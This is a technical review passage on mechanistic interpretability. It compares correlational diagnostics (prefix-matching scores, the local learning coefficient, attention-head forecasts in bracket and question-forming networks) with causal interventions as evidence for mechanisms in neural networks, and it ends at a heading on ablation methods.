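# Correlational diagnostics and causal interventions as evidence for mechanisms inside neural networks

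## What diagnostics, interventions and mechanism claims are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes down how the finished network solves a problem. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the network's internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length.

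Researchers often find that a measurable structure appears inside a network at about the time the network gains an ability. To decide whether the structure produces the ability or only accompanies it, they can use diagnostics and interventions. A diagnostic is a number that researchers compute from a network's internals, without changing them, to estimate how far some structure is present. In an intervention, researchers change something in the trained network or in its training and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

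Researchers use both diagnostics and interventions to test mechanism claims. A mechanism claim is a claim that a component performs a particular computation and that the network's behaviour depends on that component. A component is any part that researchers can measure or alter separately, such as a neuron, a layer or a direction in the space of the network's internal values. The two halves of a mechanism claim need separate evidence, because a behaviour can depend on a component whose computation nobody understands.

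### The parts of a transformer

Most experiments in this area use transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied models that split the phrase "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys".

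The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

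where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The attention part moves information between positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each position on its own. Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus all the contributions so far. Researchers can therefore take away one contribution and see what difference it makes.

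The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a common test subject that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. A final matrix, the output projection, writes the result into the residual stream. As Huang (2026) explains in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, this projection mixes all the heads of a layer, so removing one head requires zeroing its values before the projection.

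After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss, which penalizes poor predictions, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm), and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss on a batch of text.

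A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. A seed is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights or the order of its data, so that researchers can repeat the run exactly or vary it. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 19,900. They took their main results from one seed and added two supplementary runs with other seeds. Olsson and colleagues had 200 checkpoints for each of their small models but only 14 or 15 for each large one. The spacing matters because two changes that fall between consecutive checkpoints look simultaneous.

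Researchers very often use two interventions on trained networks. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution by zeroing or replacing its output, then measure what changes. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation (a value that the network computes on a given input) from one run of the network into another and measure how the output changes. Both have several variants. Researchers can also intervene during training by changing the loss, data, architecture or activations to promote or suppress a structure.

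### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. Barez and colleagues use the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer.

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and writes the identity of that token into the stream. The position of C now carries a record that B came before it.
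2. The induction head matches. At the final B, its query fits the key of any position that carries the record "preceded by B", so it attends to C.
3. The induction head copies. Its output raises the logit of the token it attends to, and C becomes more likely.

The earlier head is necessary because an attention score depends only on the two positions the head compares. Without the record from the previous-token head, the position of C holds no information about what came before C. Olsson and colleagues point out that this is why ordinary single-layer transformers do not form induction heads.

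"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head by two behaviors on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to words that would plausibly come next.

The prefix-matching score is a diagnostic for the attention part. Şahin and colleagues compute it on a sequence of $s$ random tokens followed by the first $s-1$ of them again. For head $h$ in layer $l$,

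$$\mathrm{PrefixMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A^{(l,h)}_{s+i,\;i+1},$$

where $A^{(l,h)}_{t,u}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $u$. Position $s+i$ holds the second occurrence of the $i$-th token, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed its first occurrence.

With four tokens ($s=4$), the whole sequence might read "lamp river seven coat lamp river seven". At the second "lamp", an induction head should attend to the first "river", at the second "river" to the first "seven", and at the second "seven" to "coat". If the three attention weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is their average, 0.8. A perfect head would score 1. Olsson and colleagues used a slightly different method, repeating 25 random tokens four times and averaging over ten such examples, so scores from the two papers are similar in meaning but not interchangeable.

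The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, not what it then writes. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues describe a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. That head contributed to translation between English, French and German, and they guess that later layers process its output further. Şahin and colleagues found a starker mismatch in a model they had trained with less incentive to copy, where six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the logit of the correct token. A high score is therefore only weak evidence about a head's effect.

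### Four explanations of a shared rise

In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at in-context learning, that is, at using the text of the prompt to predict better without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, and this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Researchers still dispute whether induction heads produce in-context learning, but the coincidence is a good example of what they have to explain.

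**The structure produces the ability.** Olsson and colleagues considered this the simplest interpretation of their data. It contains two easily confused claims. The first is that the finished network uses the structure, which ablation can test. The second is that the ability developed because the structure formed. Barez and colleagues stress that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint. To test the claim about development, researchers have to change when or whether the structure forms and check whether the development of the ability changes accordingly.

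**A third change produces both.** Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the network may learn at that moment how to pass information from one layer to another, which would enable induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Observation alone struggles to rule out this kind of explanation. As Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a correlation between A and B fits a common cause as well as it fits A causing B. Observation can still eliminate particular common causes. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the training settings during the transition, and they saw the same transition when they trained some small models on a different dataset. Apart from those runs, though, all their models saw the same tokens in the same order.

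**The structure is a by-product of the ability.** In this case, other components produce the ability, and the structure arises from their outputs. A related process seems to occur with prefix matching. Previous-token heads have uses besides copying, such as joining the pieces of a word that spans several tokens, and Şahin and colleagues tested whether their presence alone induces prefix matching in later heads. They took the output of an early layer from a model at step 5,000, which had previous-token heads but no strong prefix-matching heads up to that depth, and patched it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The strongest heads score above 0.8 after training, but the later heads in this experiment were untrained.

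The diagnostic and the performance measure overlap. The prefix-matching score is a test on repeated text, and the loss gap between the 50th and the 500th token is measured on ordinary text, which is also full of repetition. In the training data of Şahin and colleagues, copying an earlier pair of tokens could predict 31.7% of tokens. When they recomputed the gap using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the sudden rise in the normally trained model disappeared. This showed, without any intervention on the model, that much of the original coincidence between the two measures came from measuring copying twice.

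The four explanations predict different results for three tests.

| Explanation | Researchers stop the structure from forming | Training stops rewarding the ability | The test leaves out items that the diagnostic also covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure produces the ability | The ability comes late or never | The structure usually fails to form too | The rise remains |
| A third change produces both | The ability arrives on time | The structure arrives on time, if the third change still happens | The rise remains |
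| The structure is a by-product of the ability | The ability arrives on time | The structure fails to form | The rise remains |
| The two measures overlap | Performance falls only on the shared items | The score falls with performance on the shared items | The rise shrinks or disappears |

Real results are messier, partly because few interventions change only one thing. When Şahin and colleagues left every token that copying could predict out of the loss, copying became much worse and far fewer heads reached high prefix-matching scores. Both results are consistent with these heads producing copying, but also with the heads being a by-product of it. Only changing the heads themselves would distinguish these explanations.

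Closely spaced checkpoints also help, but only somewhat. If an ability clearly appears before a structure, the structure cannot have started it. If the structure appears first, that is only weak evidence that it caused the ability, since a common cause may act on the structure first and on the ability later. Whether the two seem to rise suddenly together can also depend on the measure. Barez and colleagues give the example of exact-match accuracy, which can jump while the probability of the correct answer improves smoothly. They also cite controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp transition came from their sum.

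### A ladder of claims

The same experiment can support a modest claim and fail to support a bold one, so it helps to have the claims in order of strength. Huang arranges them on a ladder with five rungs. Applied to an induction head, they look like this:

1. *Correlation.* The head's prefix-matching score rises and falls with the model's performance on repeated text.
2. *Decodability.* A simple classifier, usually known as a probe, can read the token that ought to come next from the network's activations.
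3. *Intervention effect.* Ablating the head lowers the probability of that token.
4. *Specific causal contribution.* Ablating the head harms the continuation of repeated text in particular, and does not simply damage the model at everything.
5. *Mechanistic role.* The head matches and copies in the way that the account of the induction circuit describes, and the model's behaviour depends on its doing so.

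Huang places the paper's main results, which come from ablations in GPT-2 small, on the third rung and explicitly declines to say that the heads "compute induction". Huang would want further evidence for that claim, such as activation patching, an analysis of how the heads' effect depends on the input, or interventions that push activations in a chosen direction.

Joshi and colleagues use an older and coarser ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Correlation and decodability both belong to association. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing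 the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. They still can't call what they changed *the* refusal mechanism, or assume that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt with which it wrongly complied.

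A probe can decode a variable from a network's activations even when interventions have no clear effect on the network's output. In *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a linear probe could recover the target variable from the residual stream by training step 1,000 in models of every size, but the models' answers reflected the variable only later. Almost all intervention effects were within the range of chance. The exceptions were some significant effects in the wrong direction early in training and one significant positive effect, at step 8,000 in a model with 12 billion parameters. Someone relying on the probe would have dated the models' use of the information far too early, if the models ever used it.

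The fourth rung requires a comparison with other behaviours. Barez and colleagues propose dividing the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. A head whose removal raised the loss by 0.4 nats on copying and 0.1 on arithmetic would score 0.8, and one whose removal raised both losses equally would score 0.5.

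A direct test of the top rung replaces the component with the computation it supposedly performs. Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported one in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer transformers without MLPs, Redwood's researchers replaced each head's real attention with idealised attention and compared the resulting loss with the loss after ablating that head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss increase caused by ablation. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches of the current one) recovered about 65%, and adding matches on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. In these small models, the textbook description of the previous-token head is therefore almost complete, but even the extended rule for the induction head misses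 about a quarter of that head's effect on the loss.

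## The case for observation: diagnostics that track training and predict behaviour

Correlation is the lowest rung of Huang's ladder, but some researchers argue that correlational evidence is enough to make a diagnostic useful. They would judge a diagnostic by how well it predicts a network's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in training. They treat whether the measured structure carries out the computation as a separate question. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of this view. *Position* (2026), an essay on training dynamics, argues for a higher standard, under which a claim about a network's internals should predict when the network will generalise, when it will fail, and which interventions would change that.

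### Progress measures for grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then improves on them abruptly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder when the sum is divided by 113). They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the others for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They looked for a progress measure, Boaz Barak and colleagues' term for a metric that improves smoothly before an ability appears.

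The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. For a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it represents each input by the sine and cosine of an angle, combines the angles of $a$ and $b$ with trigonometric identities, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Every cosine peaks when $c$ is the right answer, so they add up there and largely cancel elsewhere. The network used five "key" frequencies ($k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and this formula accounts for 95% of the variance in its logits.

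Nanda and colleagues then went back to the earlier checkpoints. At each one they decomposed the logits $z_t$ into waves in $a$ and $b$. If $\Pi z_t$ is the part made of waves in $a+b$ at the five key frequencies, and $\bar z_t$ is the constant part, their two measures are

$$\text{restricted loss} = \mathcal{L}(\bar z_t + \Pi z_t), \qquad \text{excluded loss} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(z_t - \Pi z_t).$$

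Restricted loss measures how well the network performs with only the key frequencies. Excluded loss measures how well it performs on its training pairs with those frequencies removed, which estimates how much it still relies on memory.

Together the measures divide training into three phases that the ordinary loss does not show. Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together while restricted loss stays high, so the network is memorising. From 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall. The network is shifting from memorisation to the rotation algorithm with no visible change in its answers. From 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay (a pressure in training towards smaller weights) removes the memorised solution. Test loss drops suddenly in this phase, after the network has built most of the mechanism.

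Both measures are in effect ablations rather than pure diagnostics, because computing them means removing frequencies from the network's output, which the researchers did at every checkpoint. The ablations are mild because they change the logits only after the network's own computation is over. The researchers also tracked two quantities that require no removal. The sparsity of the weights, when expressed as frequencies, rose sharply only in the last phase. The sum of the squared weights started to fall earlier, but that could accompany many kinds of change, so the early sign specific to the new algorithm came from the ablations.

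The measure could also be computed only in hindsight, because the five frequencies had to come from the trained network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no threshold for predicting when the jump will happen.

When a measurement is taken can matter as much as what is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix in similar arithmetic networks. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix uses substantially, and researchers often read a low value as a sign of a simple solution. One experiment compared two small networks without attention that had slightly different caps on the total size of their weights. Their effective ranks were about 46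 and 48 at grokking, but about 42 and 12 after much longer training. A researcher who measured only at grokking would have missed the one important difference between the networks. Across the networks of this type that fully generalised, effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value.

### The local learning coefficient

Restricted and excluded loss work only for a mechanism that researchers already understand. The local learning coefficient needs no such understanding. It measures how many ways there are to change a network's weights slightly without raising its loss. For weights $w^*$ at a minimum of the loss $\ell$, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\ell(w^*)+\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks like

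$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1},$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient ($c$ and $m$ are further constants). With one weight and a loss of $w^2$, the low-loss region has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda = 1/4$. In an ordinary statistical model $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Neural networks have many redundant weights and come out lower, so the coefficient also serves as a measure of how complex the network effectively is.

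Nobody can compute that volume for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use an estimate instead,

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_n(w)\big] - \ell_n(w^*)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_n$ is the average loss on them and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. An algorithm starts from a checkpoint, wanders among nearby weights with a preference for low loss, and records how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. The sampling moves all the weights of a working copy a little, but researchers don't remove or replace any component, and they don't need to know which components exist. Strictly, the theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, whereas Hoogland and colleagues estimate it throughout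 training. They report that the estimates stay stable if the sampler keeps close enough to the checkpoint.

They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLPs, and plotted the coefficient over time. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly flattened, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage.

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
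|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads strengthened |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The curve therefore showed when induction heads formed, without needing a definition of an induction head. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages. But the evidence is only a match in timing, and Hoogland and colleagues leave any causal connection between the coefficient and these structures to future work. The timing is also coarse, because the future previous-token and induction heads had already begun to write to and read from a shared part of the residual stream in the second stage, before this was visible in their attention patterns.

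A second, smaller model, which learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, provides more direct evidence about prediction. Late in training, the coefficient fell steeply while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. So a quantity estimated from ordinary training data changed as the model developed a weakness that ordinary test data would not reveal. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the coefficient fell partly because many weights in the model's normalisation layers collapsed.

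Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied the coefficient to grokking. The Bayesian theory behind it ranks solutions by approximately $n\ell_n + \lambda\log n$, where $\ell_n is the loss and lower is better, so if two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ ranks higher. They derived formulas for $\lambda$ in small two-layer networks and describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower $\lambda$. Estimates of $\lambda$ from the training data alone tracked the onset of generalisation. Like restricted loss, the coefficient tracks the change but does not forecast it, because the theory ranks the solutions without giving the time at which training moves between them.

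*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced versions of the local learning coefficient that apply the estimate to single parts of a network or to particular kinds of data. This brings the coefficient closer to a diagnostic of named components.

### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues tested forecasting directly. They needed many networks that give the same outputs on familiar inputs but different outputs on unfamiliar ones, so they trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the number of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$.

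- *Equal-count rule:* the string is true if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- *Nested rule:* the string is true if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position $j$.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. For example, `(())` is true under both, and `(()(` is false under both. The 1,000 out-of-distribution strings, such as `())(`, satisfied only the equal-count rule. A network that follows the nested rule should classify all of them as false.

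The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay. Each configuration was run with 15 combinations of seeds. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the equal-count rule perfectly and others came close to the nested rule. Eighteen single-layer networks, all without weight decay, instead judged an unfamiliar string by its first bracket. No single-layer network learned the nested rule.

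To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end-of-string token, where the network outputs its answer. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, the only violation is the third bracket. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on its attention weights separates the violations from the other positions, whichever group gets more attention. For example, if the weights on the four brackets are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 separates the third bracket from the rest. A *hierarchical head* tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

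Most hierarchical heads are one of two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise gives more attention to the rest. Among networks with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

These heads predicted behaviour well. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings by the nested rule. But about a third of the networks that did so lacked the head (recall was 0.68), so its absence is a weaker sign than its presence. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a transformer can check brackets with almost uniform attention, in which case it would have no hierarchical head.

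They also tested forecasts on networks held out from the fitting. Each score below is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network from the nested group above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
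| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random splits, depth, width and weight decay alone predicted which rule a network had learned better than its internals did. The second column shows what the internals add. The training settings fall to 0.54 there, which is unsurprising because the held-out networks in each test shared one depth and one weight decay. Only width still varied among the settings, and it made no significant difference to the rule. The head's 0.73 is more informative. Among networks with the same depth and weight decay, differing mostly in their seeds, the head still helps to tell which rule each one learned. The five general statistics did slightly better than the head, so the forecast doesn't depend on interpreting the head correctly.

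The second population consisted of 79 language models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, that turned English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the correct question begins with "Does" but moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't". Li and colleagues looked in the first three layers for heads that put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the models. Of these 59, 76% generalised by the correct rule, and 85% of all the models that did so had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the correct rule. Predicting the correct rule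 for every model would therefore have been right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% when predicting it only for models with such a head. This is a useful signal, but a much weaker one than in the bracket networks.

### Heads that predict a rule and suppress it

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns in the bracket networks by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on the unfamiliar strings fell in networks with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads support the nested rule, but rose in networks with sign-matching heads. Across the population, sign-matching heads correlate with the nested rule, but they hinder it in the networks that contain them. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each pattern with its average, gave the same result.

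A detail in their appendix complicates this. For the ablation result, they sorted heads by behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. When they instead sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as a forecast requires, ablating heads of either type tended to *lower* accuracy on the unfamiliar ones. The two groups only partly overlap, since a quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the unfamiliar ones. Heads sorted by behaviour on unfamiliar strings are also associated with the nested rule (precision 0.94, recall 0.53), so a structure can be a marker of a rule that it suppresses. But the heads used for the actual forecast mostly seem to support the rule.

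In the question-forming models, ablation changed average accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than a percentage point, and the models still handled every familiar sentence correctly. This null result has several possible explanations, including backup components. Li and colleagues therefore present the suppression in the bracket networks as proof that what predicts a behaviour need not causally support it, but not as the general case.

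In the same experiments, ablating heads only on familiar strings would have revealed little about what they do elsewhere, which is a problem for researchers who rely on ablation. Removing the attention patterns in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but changed accuracy on unfamiliar strings substantially. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24.

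### The instrumentalist argument

Philosophers of science disagree about whether terms such as "quark" name real things (realism) or are tools for predicting observations (instrumentalism). Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a scientific model of the network and consider it "sufficient if we can infer it from the traces it leaves". The practical aim is similar to that of an engineering tolerance, which states the range outside which an instrument may fail. Users can act on a reliable forecast of whether a network will mishandle an unusual input, even if nobody knows which components produce the error.

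Li and colleagues draw a comparison with genetics. Correlational studies have linked red hair to how people respond to painkillers, which is useful to an anaesthetist even though dyeing a patient's hair would not change their response. Interventions can mislead. For example, editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, which leads experimenters to unintentionally select cells with defective p53. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect that isolating one mechanism in a neural network will be easier.

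*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument by analogy with medicine, where doctors used blood pressure and cholesterol to predict illness before anyone had worked out the biology.

These comparisons are convincing for prediction but much less so for control. In the hair example, the correlation is useful until someone uses dye. Similarly, an engineer who wanted more bracket networks to follow the nested rule, and who trained them to have sign-matching heads on unfamiliar strings, might well get fewer. A correlation across networks cannot by itself show which interventions would change the behaviour, which is the last of the demands in *Position*.

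### Whether causal features predict better

Even when the goal is only prediction, the best predictors may be the structures that cause the behaviour. Jing Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict which individual answers Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, would get wrong after changes to the prompt such as typos, paraphrases or a switch of language.

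Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known algorithm for the task. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, so one of the algorithm's intermediate variables is whether the price exceeds the lower bound.

1. The researchers search for a subspace of the model's activations that carries this variable. The test is that copying the subspace's contents from one run into another changes the answer as the algorithm says it should.
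2. For a new input, they copy the subspace's contents into runs on several inputs that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. They check how often the altered runs give the answer that the algorithm and the copied value imply. If they usually do, the researchers predict that the model has answered the new input correctly.

Huang and colleagues compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with probes, across ten out-of-distribution settings in five tasks. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight. In one setting, they changed the language of the names in a task about who gave something to whom. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 there, on a measure where chance is 0.5, and the model's confidence scored 0.767 at best. Confidence did better in one setting with longer outputs, at 0.931 against 0.860.

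That comparison changes two things at once, because counterfactual simulation uses both different features and a different method. The paper also reports results for the same kind of probe on different features, which is a fairer test of the features alone. Averaged over the ten settings, the probe scores 0.78 on causal features, 0.71 on activations at the last token of the prompt, and 0.68 on background features, the parts of the activations outside the causal variable. Causal features still have an advantage, but it is smaller and less consistent. In one setting, the probe scored 0.67 on causal features and 0.75 on background features.

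A causal role does not guarantee predictive power either. Huang and colleagues found representations in early layers that strongly affected the output when changed but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so they would contain little information about where it fails.

The two groups' results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predict which inputs a single network will get wrong, whereas Li and colleagues compare networks to predict which rule each has learned. A head can identify the networks that learned the nested rule, because the same training tends to produce both, without helping to predict which strings one of those networks will get wrong. A sign-matching head is causal in any case, since ablating it changes the output, though in the opposite direction from what the correlation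 suggests. The heads in the question-forming models are better candidates for non-causal predictors, but their predictions were weaker.

### When a correlation across models should break

A correlation between a structure and a behaviour across networks can break when a change in the training recipe alters one but not the other. In the model that Şahin and colleagues trained with less incentive to copy, for example, most of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores worked against copying. In the bracket task, near-uniform attention can support the nested rule, so a penalty on concentrated attention during training should produce networks that follow the rule but lack the heads. Older recurrent networks (LSTMs) have no attention heads, yet every one that Li and colleagues trained leaned towards the nested rule.

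Truong found a perfect correlation in one training setup that did not hold in others. In small networks without attention, the cap on total weight size and the final effective rank had a rank correlation of −1.0, so a larger cap always went with a lower effective rank. In transformers the correlation was +0.14. When ordinary weight decay replaced the cap, the relationship reversed. Truong had preregistered the test of generality and reports the failure as a negative result.

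Other correlations have held in new models. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers of five architectures under many settings, then measured the cloud of internal activations produced by images of each class. Networks whose clouds had fewer effective dimensions did worse when their features were reused for new classes. So did networks with lower "utility", a related measure of how well a cloud's geometry separates the classes. The group then tested both markers on 20 public architectures, each with an older and a newer set of weights from different training recipes. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original classes. Where the older weights had higher dimension and utility, they did better on new classes, as the markers predicted.

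In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly comparing kinds of evidence. They ranked 48 image classifiers by expected accuracy on an unfamiliar visual style. Their score compares circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that carry the prediction for each class. It is high if each class keeps its circuit from one style to another and different classes use different circuits. The score's rank correlation with actual accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14 for three standard measures of similarity between activations. This favours looking at how a network computes over looking at its activations alone, but the score is still only correlated with accuracy across models. Their proof that it recovers the true ranking assumes that more accurate models have higher scores, which they checked on their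 models but did not derive.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists detecting generalisation failures among the significant challenges still facing interpretability. A public contest, the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), now addresses it. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In the organisers' trials with one model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty 69%, with margins of error of 7 to 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers keep 30 test problems private, but every type of model in the private test also appears in the public data, so the contest tests forecasts about new problems more than about new models.

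A test to decide between the two views would hold out models and training recipes as well as inputs. One side would forecast from observed patterns and the other from features selected by intervention. Both would use only familiar inputs and commit to their forecasts before anyone ran the models on unfamiliar ones, and both would have to beat a forecast from the training settings. Some of the held-out recipes should deliberately suppress the observed pattern while leaving the rule learnable. If forecasts from causal features held up there and those from observed patterns failed, researchers would have a reason to run interventions even when they care only about prediction. Li and colleagues have released their 270 bracket networks, so a small version of the test needs few new models. The correlation of 0.24 suggests that simple ablation scores from familiar strings would predict poorly, and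 that the causal side would need something closer to counterfactual simulation.

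## The case for intervening on the trained network: ablation and activation patching

A network can hold information that it never uses. For example, if one layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural but no later layer uses that information, a probe can decode it, but overwriting it changes no output. Many researchers therefore accept that an output depends on a component only after an experiment shows that changing the component changes the output. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, prefer causal methods to probing for this reason.

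The view spread as a reaction to probing. Around 2018, researchers had large language models that worked well for unknown reasons, and they trained many probes to find out what the models encoded. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey of causal methods, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues note that those studies often made claims without checking them causally. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads by their causal effect on a model's output, and their work made interventions much more popular.

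### Zero, mean and resample ablation

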